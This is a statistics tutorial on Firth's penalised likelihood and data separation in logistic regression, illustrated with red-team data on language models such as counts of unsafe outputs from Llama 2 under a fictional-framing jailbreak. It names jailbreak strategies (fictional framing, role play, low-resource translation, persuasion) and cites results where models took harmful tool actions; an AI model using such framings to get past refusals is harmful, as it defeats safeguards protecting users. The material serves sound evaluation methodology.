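# Firth's penalised likelihood for separated red-team data: estimating which prompt features drive unsafe outputs when the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite

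## What does a red-team regression estimate, and what does a perfect split do to it?

Firth's penalised likelihood is a method for fitting regression models. The statistician David Firth proposed it in 1993 to reduce bias, but analysts also use it because it gives a finite answer on data for which the standard method, maximum likelihood, has none. Red-teaming of AI systems can easily produce such data.

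Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures. With a language model, people or programs write prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and evaluators count how often the attempts succeed. Evaluators usually also want to know which features of a prompt matter, such as its language, its topic or its framing as fiction, and they often use regression to find out. If harmful answers occur only when a feature is present, the evidence that the feature matters looks strongest, but the regression fails because the estimated effect is infinite.

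### One row per trial

A red-team dataset is a table with one row per trial. A trial is one prompt to the model under test and one response, which a person, a classifier or another language model grades. The outcome column holds a 1 if the grader judges the response to be an unsafe output, meaning harmful compliance with the request, and a 0 for anything else, usually a refusal. The remaining columns hold the prompt's features.

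In a typical study, *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), 26 red-teamers wrote 726 prompts, and each prompt went to four models, giving 2,904 responses. The team recorded each prompt's kind of harm, its attack strategy and whether it contained an image. Human annotators rated the responses on a five-point scale of harm, so an analyst who wants a 0/1 outcome has to choose a cut-off. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) obtained 20,812 usable rows from 22,500 automated attacks. A language model scored each response from 1 to 10, and they counted a score of 6 or more as a success.

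The simplest summary of such a table is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat this rate as an estimate of an unknown probability in a wider population, like the survival rate in a clinical trial. Two rates are worth comparing only if the probabilities behind them are comparable, and often they aren't. One study they criticise compared an attack that had one response per request with an attack that had 392, any one of which could count as the success. A request with a 1% chance of success per response will succeed at least once in 392 independent tries about 98% of the time.

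Raw rates can mislead even when everyone had the same number of tries, because features tend to occur together. Suppose a model complies with 40% of requests on topic A and 10% on topic B, and role play makes no difference to either. Red-teamers use role play in 80 of their 100 trials on topic A but in only 20 of their 100 trials on topic B. The 100 role-play trials then yield 32 + 2 = 34 unsafe outputs, and the other 100 yield 8 + 8 = 16. The raw rate is 18 percentage points higher with role play, even though role play has no effect. A regression that includes both topic and role play compares role-play trials with other trials on the same topic, and estimates the effect of role play as zero.

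Another argument for regression is precision. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks with regressions that allow for differences between test items. These regressions quantified uncertainty more efficiently than the regression-free methods did. The benchmarks measured accuracy, not safety, but the data are structured much like red-team data, with many items and a binary outcome for each.

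### Odds, coefficients and likelihood

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's refusals, on three small open-weight models. They applied each jailbreak to the same 50 harmful requests and also sent the requests in plain form as a baseline. One jailbreak wraps the request in a science-fiction scenario. On Vicuna-7B, one of the models, the plain requests produced 12 unsafe outputs out of 50 and the science-fiction versions produced 16.

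The probability of an unsafe output is 0.24 for plain requests. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, $p/(1-p)$, so here they are 12/38, or about 0.32. With the framing they are 16/34, or about 0.47. The framing therefore multiplies the odds of an unsafe output by (16/34)/(12/38), or about 1.49. This factor is called the odds ratio, and a value of 1 would mean no difference.

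Logistic regression works with the logarithm of the odds. For a single feature $x$, equal to 1 when the framing is present and 0 when it is absent, the model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1 x.$$

The intercept $b_0$ is the log-odds for plain requests, here −1.15. The coefficient $b_1$ is the change in log-odds associated with the framing, 0.40, which is the logarithm of the odds ratio, 1.49. With more features, each coefficient is the difference in log-odds between trials that differ in that feature but match on all the others in the model.

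Log-odds have two advantages over probabilities here. They run from minus infinity to plus infinity, so no combination of features can push a fitted probability below 0 or above 1. They also give more weight to a given percentage-point change near 0% or 100% than to the same change near 50%. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, though the first is a much larger relative change. The odds ratio is about 5.2 for the first rise and about 1.2 for the second.

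Software finds the coefficients by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. Suppose three of ten trials are unsafe. If the true probability of an unsafe output were 0.1, the probability of that exact sequence would be $0.1^3 \times 0.9^7$, about 0.0005. At 0.5 it would be about 0.0010, and at 0.3 about 0.0022. This probability is highest at 0.3, the observed share of unsafe trials, so 0.3 is the maximum likelihood estimate.

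Now suppose none of the ten trials is unsafe. The likelihood is $(1-p)^{10}$, which is 0.35 at $p = 0.1$, 0.90 at $p = 0.01$ and 0.99 at $p = 0.001$, and is highest at $p = 0$. The maximum likelihood estimate is therefore zero, which is an ordinary value for a probability but corresponds to log-odds of minus infinity.

### Fifteen against zero

This is what happens with another model in the same study, Llama 2-7B, and these counts are the running example.

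| Llama 2-7B, same 50 requests | Unsafe outputs | Other outputs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0 | 50 | 0% |
| Fictional framing | 15 | 35 | 30% |

The counts in each cell come from one response per request, sampled at a temperature of 0.8, where the same prompt can produce different answers on different tries. A language model, Qwen3-30B, scored each response for refusal, specificity and convincingness, and a combined score above 0.5 counted as unsafe. The choice of grader matters a great deal. For the framed requests, a keyword filter counted 24 successes and a fine-tuned classifier counted none. Nguyen and colleagues report the rates without claiming statistical significance. The regression results below are calculated directly from their counts.

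For a table with two rows and two columns, nobody needs software to find the coefficient. Šinkovec, Geroldinger and Heinze (2019), in *Bring More Data!—A Good Advice?*, give the formula, which for these trials is

$$b_1 = \log\frac{\text{safe plain} \times \text{unsafe framed}}{\text{unsafe plain} \times \text{safe framed}}.$$

For Vicuna this is the log of (38 × 16)/(12 × 34), or 0.40 as before. For Llama 2 it is the log of (50 × 15)/(0 × 35), which is undefined because the denominator is zero.

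The likelihood shows what lies behind the division by zero. Write $p_0$ for the fitted probability of an unsafe output from a plain request and $p_1$ for the one with the framing. The logarithm of the likelihood, which has its peak in the same place as the likelihood and is easier to handle, is

$$50\log(1-p_0) + 15\log p_1 + 35\log(1-p_1).$$

The last two terms are largest at $p_1 = 0.3$. If $p_1$ stays there while the framing coefficient grows, the intercept must fall by the same amount, because the two add up to the log-odds of 0.3, and $p_0$ falls with it.

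| Framing coefficient | Odds ratio | Fitted chance of an unsafe output, plain request | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 5.5% | −33.362 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.78% | −30.934 |
| 6 | 403 | 0.11% | −30.596 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 0.014% | −30.550 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.002% | −30.544 |

The log-likelihood approaches −30.543 without reaching it. For any finite intercept and coefficient, not just those in the table, subtracting 1 from the intercept and adding 1 to the coefficient improves the overall fit. The fit to the 50 framed trials stays the same, because it depends only on the sum of the two numbers, while the fit to the 50 plain trials improves, because $p_0$ moves closer to zero. No finite pair therefore maximises the likelihood. Statisticians call such data separated, and separation can involve a weighted sum of several features as well as a single feature.

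The difference between the raw rates, 30% and 0%, is still a finite 30 percentage points, and the fitted probabilities approach those two rates as the coefficient diverges. The problem arises only on the log-odds scale, where 0% corresponds to negative infinity.

An infinite estimate hides large differences between results. On the third model, Qwen3-8B, the plain requests also gave 0 unsafe outputs and the fictional framing gave 25, so the coefficient is again infinite. On Llama 2, translating the requests into languages with little training data gave only 1 unsafe output out of 50, counting the best of four responses for each request, but its coefficient against the plain baseline is also infinite. Counts of 1, 15 and 25 unsafe outputs all produce the same estimate, so an analyst who used it to rank prompt features would learn nothing about which matters most.

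The infinite estimate also doesn't mean that Llama 2 never produces unsafe outputs in response to plain requests, because the zero in the table comes from only 50 single tries. When Nguyen and colleagues sent the same requests 100 times each, half of them produced at least one output that the Qwen3 grader accepted as unsafe. Such zeros are common enough when the behaviour is rare. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no cases in the first versions of their tests, and *Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of whether chatbots refer distressed users to professional help, used Firth's method because its mildest prompts could produce no referrals.

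### When a feature "drives" unsafe outputs

Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo (2026), in *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, by default read a regression coefficient as an association between feature and outcome, conditional on whatever else is in the model. The fitted model alone doesn't show that a feature drives unsafe outputs or raises their risk, though people who run red-team regressions tend to say so. Arnold, Davies and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, stress that fitting a regression involves no assumption about causes and permits no conclusion about them without further, strong assumptions. Both papers are about medicine, but the point applies equally here.

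A coefficient can be interpreted causally if the evaluators assigned the feature independently of everything else that affects the outcome. If the red-teamers chose the feature, there may be other explanations. The data of Van Doren and Ford contain features of both kinds. The red-teamers picked their own strategies, and 254 of the 726 prompts used role play. They may have used it when a request looked hard, or when they had a clever story ready, and either habit would affect its coefficient. Modality is easier to interpret causally. Each of the 363 prompts with an image had a text-only twin with the same strategy, so differences in strategy cannot explain why the text versions did slightly better.

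Feffer and colleagues make this distinction in their study. They assigned the type of harm that the attack instructions named and how narrowly the instructions named it, but they only recorded whether the instructions contained worked examples. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time with examples and 14.4% without, but whether the instructions had examples depended on which of five existing templates they used. With so few templates, anything else that the ones with examples have in common could explain some of the gap, so Feffer and colleagues call this evidence observational.

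Adding more features to the regression only partly solves the problem. It removes the distortion from a recorded common cause, like the topic in the role-play illustration, but it can also hide part of a feature's effect. Suppose role play makes prompts longer, and longer prompts succeed more often. If the model includes prompt length, role play's coefficient leaves out the part of its effect that comes from longer prompts. Since one model applies the same adjustments to every feature, its coefficients generally can't all be total effects. Epidemiologists call reading them that way the "Table 2 fallacy", after the table where medical papers usually list the coefficients.

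Experiments avoid most of this. Järviniemi and colleagues drew the values of 12 features at random, independently of one another. A factorial design gets the same independence by running every combination. An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, tried each of their multiple-choice questions under all 32 combinations of five on-off prompt features, then fitted a logistic regression. They coded the features −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, so switching a feature on moves the log-odds by twice its coefficient, and their coefficients can't be compared directly with those from studies that use 0 and 1. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) applies the idea to parts of harmful requests. It crosses the original topic, requested operation and specifying detail with neutral or missing versions, and computes the effect of each part as an average difference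 in rates, which stays finite even if some combinations produce no successes.

In the running example, a small factorial design, each of the 50 requests went to Llama 2 both with and without the framing. Differences in difficulty between requests therefore can't explain why 15 outputs were graded unsafe with the framing and 0 without it, and we can fairly say that the framing raised the rate in this experiment. The design deals with confounding by request, but it doesn't prevent separation, so the coefficient is still infinite. The causal claim applies only to the template as a whole, which adds a story, several characters and a good deal of text, and we can't tell from these data which of these matters. It also applies to only one old model. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, ran 126,000 conversations with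 three later reasoning models and found that persuasive wording also raised compliance, but that is a different kind of framing.

The coefficient on a framing, and hence its odds ratio, depends on whether the model also includes the difficulty of the request, even in a perfect experiment. Suppose half of the requests are easy to exploit and half are hard, and a framing raises the unsafe rate from 50% to 90% on the easy ones and from 10% to 50% on the hard ones. The odds ratio is 9 in each half. In the pooled data, the rate rises from 30% to 70%, which is an odds ratio of only 5.4. This happens without any confounding, and the rise is 40 points in each half and in the pooled data. Two analysts with the same flawless data can therefore report different odds ratios and both be right.

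## Why does the maximum likelihood estimate become infinite, and how can one detect it?

In the Llama 2 table, one empty cell makes the coefficient infinite, which is easy to see from the four counts. With a dozen features, there may be no obvious empty cell, and the software may print an ordinary-looking number. The estimate is still infinite if some weighted sum of the features separates the unsafe outputs from the safe ones.

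### Separation and overlap

Albert and Anderson (1984) sorted datasets with a yes/no outcome into three cases. Kosmidis and Firth (2020), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, restate these cases as inequalities about a score for each trial. The score is the intercept's weight plus the sum of each feature's value times its weight. The weights are the same for every trial and can take any values, as long as they are not all zero.

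- Complete separation: some set of weights gives every unsafe output a score above zero and every safe output a score below zero.
- Quasi-complete separation: no weights manage that, but some give every unsafe output a score of at least zero and every safe output a score of at most zero. Some trials then score exactly zero.
- Overlap: whatever the weights, at least one trial falls on the wrong side of zero.

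Suppose six trials differ only in $x$, the number of sentences in the prompt that put pressure on the model.

| Case | $x$ for the safe outputs | $x$ for the unsafe outputs | Separating score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete separation | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | $x - 3.5$ |
| Quasi-complete separation | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 4, 5 | $x - 3$ |
| Overlap | 1, 2, 4 | 3, 5, 6 | none |

The Llama 2 data are quasi-completely separated. A weight of −1 on the intercept and +1 on the fictional framing gives each plain request a score of −1 and each framed request a score of 0. All the plain requests produced safe outputs, while the framed requests produced both safe and unsafe outputs and lie on the dividing line.

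Separation can also involve two features when neither separates the data alone. Here is an invented example with 40 trials.

| Role play | Warning in the system prompt | Unsafe outputs | Safe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2 | 8 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 10 |
| Yes | No | 10 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 4 | 6 |

An analyst who tabulates one feature at a time will miss the separation. Role play has 14 unsafe outputs in 20 trials, against 2 in 20 without it, and the warning has 4 in 20, against 12 in 20 without it. But weights of 0 on the intercept, +1 on role play and −1 on the warning separate the data. A zero in the full table is not enough to establish separation either. If one of the ten role-play trials without a warning had ended in a refusal, the data would overlap, although the second row would still have no unsafe outputs.

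### Why the likelihood has no peak

The proof that separation rules out a finite estimate takes only a few lines. Write $x_i$ for the features of trial $i$, with a 1 in front for the intercept, $\beta$ for the coefficients, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ for the function that turns log-odds into a probability. The log-likelihood is

$$\ell(\beta) = \sum_{\text{unsafe}} \log \sigma(x_i^\top\beta) + \sum_{\text{safe}} \log \sigma(-x_i^\top\beta).$$

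Let $\gamma$ be a set of separating weights, and suppose we move the coefficients from $\beta$ to $\beta + t\gamma$ for some positive $t$. The number inside $\sigma$ changes by $t\,x_i^\top\gamma$ for an unsafe output and by $-t\,x_i^\top\gamma$ for a safe one. Both changes are at least zero by the definition of separating weights. Since $\sigma$ is increasing, no term of the sum falls. Unless a feature is redundant, at least one trial has a nonzero score $x_i^\top\gamma$, and its term rises. Any finite set of coefficients can therefore be improved, so none maximises the likelihood.

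Under overlap, by contrast, every direction has at least one trial on the wrong side. As the coefficients move further in that direction, the fitted probability of that trial's actual outcome approaches zero, and so does the likelihood of the whole dataset. The likelihood therefore peaks at a finite point. *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Sablica, Hornik and Rusch, 2026) proves that the estimate is infinite under separation and finite under overlap for a much wider class of models, including those for ordered grades. An evaluator who keeps a five-point harm scale instead of reducing it to 0 and 1 can therefore still get an infinite estimate.

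### Which coefficients are infinite

Separation usually leaves some of the estimates finite. In the role-play example, the role-play coefficient goes to plus infinity and the warning coefficient goes to minus infinity, but the intercept converges to log(2/8), or −1.39. The sum of the two coefficients also converges, to 0.98, because the trials with both features contain both outcomes.

Kosmidis and Firth estimated the strength of each NBA team from 262 games. The Philadelphia 76ers lost all 17 of their games, so their estimate is minus infinity, while the estimates for all the other teams are finite.

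The same thing happens when evaluators compare many AI models and some never fail. In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models harmful workplace requests along with tools to carry them out. They then regressed harmful action on the language, the system prompt, the kind of request, the social pressure applied and the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 took no harmful action in 6,480 trials each, so their coefficients were minus infinity, and Bonás and colleagues left them out. This doesn't change the other maximum likelihood estimates, because in the limit the regression predicts those trials perfectly and they add no information. However, the results then describe only the 27 models that sometimes did harm, including the finding that replacing an ethical system prompt with a neutral one multiplied the odds of harm by 11.5.

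Which coefficients are infinite also depends on the baseline. In the Llama 2 data, both the intercept and the framing coefficient are infinite. If the analyst instead codes framed requests as 0 and plain ones as 1, the intercept is −0.85 and only the coefficient for plain requests is infinite. If Bonás and colleagues had used GPT-5.4 as the baseline model, the coefficients of all 27 models that did harm would have been infinite.

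### What the software prints

Software reports a finite coefficient even when the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite, because it increases the likelihood in steps and stops when a step barely improves the fit. On separated data, each step soon adds about 1 to the diverging coefficient but improves the fit less and less. With its default settings, glm, the standard function in the statistical language R, stops after 18 steps on the Llama 2 counts and gives a coefficient of 18.72 with a standard error of about 1,521. With a stopping rule a hundred times stricter, it gives 23.72 and about 18,500. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (Zietkiewicz and Kosmidis, 2023) describes such values as artefacts of an optimiser that stopped too early.

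Rusch, Sablica and Hornik (2026) give a real example of this in *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall*. In a survey of 659 people about trips to Lake Somerville in Texas, everyone who had paid the lake's annual fee had also visited it. Rusch et al. used glm to regress visits on the fee and two travel costs. The fee's coefficient was 15.98, an odds ratio of nearly nine million, with a standard error of 602.91 and a p-value of 0.98. glm gave no warning. Someone who reads only the p-value will conclude that the fee is unrelated to visiting, and may drop it from the model.

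That p-value comes from a Wald test, which divides the coefficient by its standard error and checks whether the ratio is far from zero. The standard error depends on how sharply the likelihood curves at the point where the software stopped. As the coefficient grows, the likelihood flattens and the standard error grows exponentially, so the ratio shrinks towards zero. Here are the values for the Llama 2 data at various possible stopping points.

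| Framing coefficient | Standard error | Ratio | Wald p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 2.88 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 1.64 | 2.44 | 0.015 |
| 6 | 4.35 | 1.38 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 11.8 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 32.1 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

Each row fits the data better than the one above it but looks less significant, a pattern called the Hauck–Donner effect. The evidence for a framing effect is still strong. The maximum log-likelihood is −42.27 without the effect, and the limit is −30.54 with it, so the counts are more than 100,000 times as probable when the model includes the effect.

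### Why the usual warning signs are unreliable

Separation is noticeable when it produces a huge coefficient with an even larger standard error, but a log link, which models the logarithm of the probability instead of the log-odds, can hide these signs. When Rusch and colleagues refitted the lake data with a log link, the fee's coefficient was 0.72, with a standard error of 0.08 and a p-value near zero, so nothing looked wrong. Under a log link the probability is $e^{\text{score}}$, which reaches 1 when the score reaches 0, so even a group that always visits doesn't need an infinite coefficient. Sablica and colleagues point out that the maximum likelihood estimate can then be finite despite separation.

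This fit was still wrong, because it gave fee payers an 80% chance of visiting although all of them had visited. R printed 30 warnings, including one that the algorithm hadn't converged, but it doesn't store them with the fitted model, so an analyst who opens the saved result later won't see them. A log link also doesn't prevent an infinite estimate in the typical red-team case, a feature with no unsafe outputs, because $e^{\text{score}}$ is above 0 at every finite score.

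Software can also fail to give a warning. Rusch and colleagues modelled turnout among 6,544 Ohio voters with probit regression, which is closely related to logistic regression. None of the 757 people whose household's party affiliation was unknown had voted. The coefficient for that group was −6.43, with a standard error of 31.5 and a p-value of 0.84, and R printed no warning. A bias-reduced fit, using a relative of Firth's method, gave −4.02 with a standard error of 0.45. Conversely, in a dataset of 120 observations, R warned of fitted probabilities of 0 or 1 although the data overlapped.

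R gives no warning in cases like the Llama 2 data because it warns only when a fitted probability is within about $2 \times 10^{-15}$ of 0 or 1. The default fit stops when the probability for plain requests is still about $3 \times 10^{-9}$.

Other packages detect separation differently. SAS assumes overlap if the fit converges within eight steps; otherwise it looks for fitted probabilities close to 1 and large standard errors. SPSS does something similar. Stata checks before fitting, but Rusch and colleagues couldn't find documentation of its method. If Stata finds quasi-complete separation, it prints a note and by default removes the responsible feature, along with the trials that feature predicts perfectly. In a red-team analysis, this could remove the feature with the most extreme result from the table of coefficients.

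Simulations show that whether a separated fit fails to converge depends heavily on the software settings. Van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, generated 10,000 small datasets with one feature and found separation in 5.8% of them. Under R's defaults, the fit failed to converge in 5.12% of the datasets. With a stricter tolerance and twice as many steps allowed, only 0.09% failed, because the extra steps let nearly all the separated fits reach a point flat enough to count as convergence. Flagging any coefficient above 3.9 in absolute value picked out 16.64% of the datasets, far more than were separated. In *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026), a simulation study of trials with 30 or 60 participants, separation occurred in over 30% of runs in some settings, while non-convergence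 was rare throughout.

To detect separation, van Smeden and colleagues preferred to refit the model with 1, 2, 3 and up to 30 fitting steps and watch the standard errors, which settle if the estimates are finite and keep growing if the data are separated. This is much better than checking a single standard error, which can be large just because a feature is rare, but it still needs a cut-off for how much growth indicates separation.

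### Testing for separation with a linear program

One can also search for separating weights without fitting the model. The conditions on the weights are all linear inequalities, so the search is a linear program, which means maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints. K. Konis developed this approach in a 2007 Oxford thesis, and the R package detectseparation implements it.

1. Write each trial as a row, with a 1 for the intercept followed by the values of the features.
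2. Reverse all the signs in the rows of safe outputs. A set of weights now separates the data if no row has a negative score and at least one has a positive score.
3. Limit each weight to the range from −1 to 1. Without limits, doubling a set of separating weights would double the total score, and the program would have no largest value.
4. Find the weights that make the total score as large as possible while no row's score is negative.
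5. If the largest total is zero, the data overlap and every estimate is finite. If it is positive, the data are separated, and the weights that aren't zero show which coefficients are infinite and in which direction.

For Llama 2, the 50 plain requests become rows of (−1, 0). The 15 unsafe framed outputs become rows of (1, 1), and the 35 safe ones become rows of (−1, −1). Because the framed rows have opposite signs, their scores are all non-negative only if the two weights sum to zero. The total score is then −50 times the intercept's weight, which reaches its maximum of 50 when that weight is −1 and the framing's weight is +1. Because this maximum is positive, the data are separated, and the estimates are minus infinity for the intercept and plus infinity for the framing coefficient. In the Vicuna data, 12 plain requests also produced unsafe outputs, which add rows of (1, 0). Together with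 the rows of (−1, 0), they force the intercept's weight to be zero, so the framing's weight must be zero too. The largest total is therefore zero, and the estimates are finite.

Sablica and colleagues base their test on the dual of this problem. The data overlap exactly when each row can be multiplied by its own positive number so that the rows add up to zero. This is possible for Vicuna, whose rows come in opposite pairs, but not for Llama 2, because nothing cancels its (−1, 0) rows.

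A newer R package, divoRce, by Rusch and colleagues, also covers models for ordered and multi-category outcomes. It lists the trials that contribute to the separation and distinguishes complete from quasi-complete separation. It can calculate with exact fractions, which matters because ordinary computer arithmetic often returns a tiny number where the true answer is zero. The function in detectseparation treats anything below 0.0001 as zero. When Rusch and colleagues lowered this tolerance to $10^{-16}$ on the lake data, the function wrongly classified the coefficients for both travel costs as infinite too. With exact fractions, only the fee had a nonzero weight.

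Linear programs can be slow on large datasets. Zietkiewicz and Kosmidis had 37 covariates and about 5.5 million flights, and their check hadn't finished after 12 hours on a laptop. *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models* (2019) describes similar trouble with models that have very many regressors. Red-team data are usually easier, because repeated rows don't affect whether the data overlap. Five on-off features have at most 32 combinations, each with two possible outcomes, so the program needs at most 64 distinct rows, however many trials there were. For larger tables, testing a subset first can help. If the subset overlaps and contains enough variation to estimate every coefficient, the full data must overlap too, but separation in a subset doesn't establish whether the full data are separated.

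### When to expect separation

The simplest cause is a low failure rate. If a feature appears in $n$ independent trials, each with true probability $p$ of an unsafe output, the chance of seeing no unsafe outputs is $(1-p)^n$.

| True unsafe rate | 30 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 0.6% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 1% | 74% | 37% | 4.9% | 0.004% |
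| 0.1% | 97% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

When a feature's true rate of unsafe outputs is 1%, there is a 74% chance that 30 trials will produce none. Suppose an evaluator runs 30 trials in each of ten languages, and the true rate is 1% in all of them. On average, about seven languages will have no unsafe outputs, and the chance that every language has at least one is about one in 700,000. Separation is therefore practically certain if the model has a separate coefficient for each language.

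So the number of unsafe outputs matters more than the number of trials, at least while unsafe outputs are rarer than safe ones. In simulations with a single on-off feature, van Smeden and colleagues found that separation was rare when the less common outcome occurred at least 18 times. Separation was more frequent when the feature had a stronger effect, which is a problem for red-teaming because evaluators look for strong effects.

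More features also make separation more likely, because each adds a weight that could help split the data. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) derives a threshold for large datasets with normally distributed features. The data almost always overlap when the number of features per trial is below this threshold, and are almost always separated when it is above. If the features have no effect, the threshold is 0.5 when both outcomes are equally common and 0.255 when one makes up 90% of the trials. The formula gives about 0.052 for an unsafe rate of 1%, so 1,000 trials with about ten unsafe outputs would almost always be separated if there were more than about 52 features. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) finds a similarly sharp threshold for other yes/no models and a wider family of feature distributions. For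 comparison, *Please Reach Out* fits 45 parameters to 840 responses from each chatbot, or 0.054 per response, though its outcome is a referral and needn't be as rare as 1%.

These thresholds are optimistic for red-team data because they fall towards zero as the features' effects get stronger. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (Chang, 2026) reports simulations in which five features had strong effects and the outcome representing an unsafe output had a rate of 1%. With 1,000 trials, 80% of the fits were unstable when there were 20 features (0.02 per trial), and all of them were when there were 50. Chang counts fits with very large coefficients as unstable even without separation, so these figures overstate how often the maximum likelihood estimate was infinite. But with three features and 100 trials, 38% of the datasets contained only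 one of the two possible outcomes, which guarantees an infinite estimate.

The thresholds also assume continuous features, but most features in a red-team table are binary. A single binary feature can separate the data at any ratio of features to trials. The Llama 2 table has one feature for 100 trials, far below any of these thresholds.

A large dataset also gives little protection against separation if it has more categories. Bonás and colleagues ran 194,400 trials, but each model's coefficient depends on that model's 6,480 trials. If a model's true rate of harmful action were one in 10,000 and its trials were independent, there would be about a 52% chance of seeing no harmful action in those 6,480 trials.

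## Did rare failures, a hard block or the grader cause the split?

A linear program can show that data are separated but not why. In the Llama 2 data, the 50 plain requests produced no unsafe outputs, and there are three possible reasons. The model may comply with such requests so rarely that none of the 50 tries produced a failure. The true coefficient is then finite, and more trials would eventually turn up a failure. A filter may stop every such request, in which case the true coefficient is infinite and more trials won't change it. Or the grading rule may have produced the zeros. The coefficient then describes the grader as much as the model, and the evaluators need to regrade the existing responses before collecting new ones.

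### Failures that are rare but possible

Statisticians distinguish sampling zeros from structural zeros. *A comparison of zero-inflated and hurdle models for modeling zero-inflated count data* attributes structural zeros to people who were never at risk of the event, and sampling zeros to people who were at risk but had no event during the study.

Šinkovec and colleagues give two examples of sampling zeros. In a study of intestinal parasites in birds, none of the 17 seed-eating birds had parasites. After the investigators collected more data, 2 of 30 did. In a study of four bowel purgatives, when 4,132 patients had been included, colonoscopy had succeeded for every patient who took one of the purgatives. By 5,000 patients, that group had one failure.

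Removing separation by collecting more data can require a much larger sample. In their simulations, Šinkovec and colleagues added observations until the separation disappeared, which in the worst setting took 11.8 times the original sample on average. Where separation was common, this stopping rule also biased the coefficient towards zero. After accounting for the extra data, they found that Firth's method on the original sample was more efficient in all but four of 72 settings.

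For language models without a filter, rare failures are often the most likely explanation. Nguyen and colleagues' results for Llama 2 fit this: when they repeated each plain request 100 times, half of the requests had at least one output graded unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts under each of 49 decoding configurations. The average attack success rate of a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, the success probability of more prompts increased from practically zero to slightly above it. Seeing no unsafe outputs at a low temperature is therefore weak evidence about how a model behaves when users run it at a higher one.

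Ordinary sampling finds very rare failures slowly. If a request fails once in 10,000 tries, 500 responses will contain no failure 95% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a faster method, importance sampling. The researchers alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sample responses from that version, and reweight them to reflect how probable they are under the original model. About 500 samples are then enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outside evaluators can't use it on a closed model.

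### A failure probability of exactly zero

A filter may reject a prompt before the model sees it, or replace every harmful answer with a fixed refusal. If either happens to every prompt with some feature, the feature's true coefficient is minus infinity, and any finite estimate is wrong, including a penalised one. Šinkovec and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that separation is an accident of sampling. An evaluator who has confirmed a block should report the unsafe-output rate for the blocked prompts as zero by design and fit the regression to the other trials.

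Probabilities of exactly zero can also arise without a filter, because common settings for running a language model discard unlikely tokens (words or parts of words). Nguyen and colleagues ran Llama 2 with such settings. At each step the software kept only the 40 most probable tokens, and of those only the smallest group that held 90% of the probability. A response that needs a discarded token has probability zero, even though the model in principle gives every possible next token some positive probability.

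Deterministic decoding goes further and always picks the most probable token. Each prompt then has only one response, so its failure probability is either 0 or 1. The zero is therefore structural for the 50 prompts tested but not for the feature, because another prompt with the same feature might fail.

Even the zero for an individual prompt is less certain than it looks. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A language model graded each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature zero, where the seed should make no difference, 5% to 12% of prompts still changed label between seeds, depending on the model. Larsen attributes this to small numerical differences in the hardware's arithmetic and to inconsistent grading. For one model, inconsistent grading alone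 accounted for at least 9 of the 81 changes.

### Why zeros can't prove a block

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe a model that allows for both kinds of zero. Let $\theta_i$ be the probability that one attempt on request $i$ succeeds. A share $\pi$ of requests can never succeed, and the success probabilities of the rest follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1:

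$$\theta_i \sim \pi\,\delta_0 + (1-\pi)\,\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta).$$

The point mass at zero, $\delta_0$, represents requests whose success probability is exactly zero. With $N$ independent attempts per request, the expected share of requests with at least one success is $1 - E[(1-\theta)^N]$. As $N$ grows, this share levels off at $1-\pi$, whereas without the point mass it would approach 100%.

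It is hard to tell whether the curve has levelled off or is still climbing very slowly. If a request's true failure rate is zero, $n$ tries will produce no failures, but a rate of $0.01/n$ would also produce none 99% of the time. A single genuine unsafe output disproves a complete block, but safe outputs cannot prove one, because however large $n$ is, some positive rate fits the data almost as well as zero does.

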